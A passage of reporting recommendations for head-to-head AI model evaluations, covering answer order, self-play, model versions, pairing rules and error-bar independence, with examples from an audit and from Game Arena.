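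- The role and position of each system in every encounter, such as who was the buyer and whose answer came first. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with a model judge, only 15.9 per cent controlled the order of the answers.
- Self-play results, in separate cells and not mixed into a system's average against others.
- The exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, the prompts and the sampling settings. Companies may update a model without notice, in which case two encounters under one name may involve different systems. The developer and any parent model also belong here, so that an analyst can group related systems.
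- The rule that decided who met whom, and any later changes to it. *Game Arena* gives every pair the same number of games, but its developers plan to concentrate on closely matched models. This would save encounters, but analysts would then need the rule and the order of play.
- The unit that the error bars treat as independent, and what they hold fixed. *Game Arena* resamples whole poker episodes, because the models can see earlier hands from the same episode. Its intervals still hold the nine opponents fixed.
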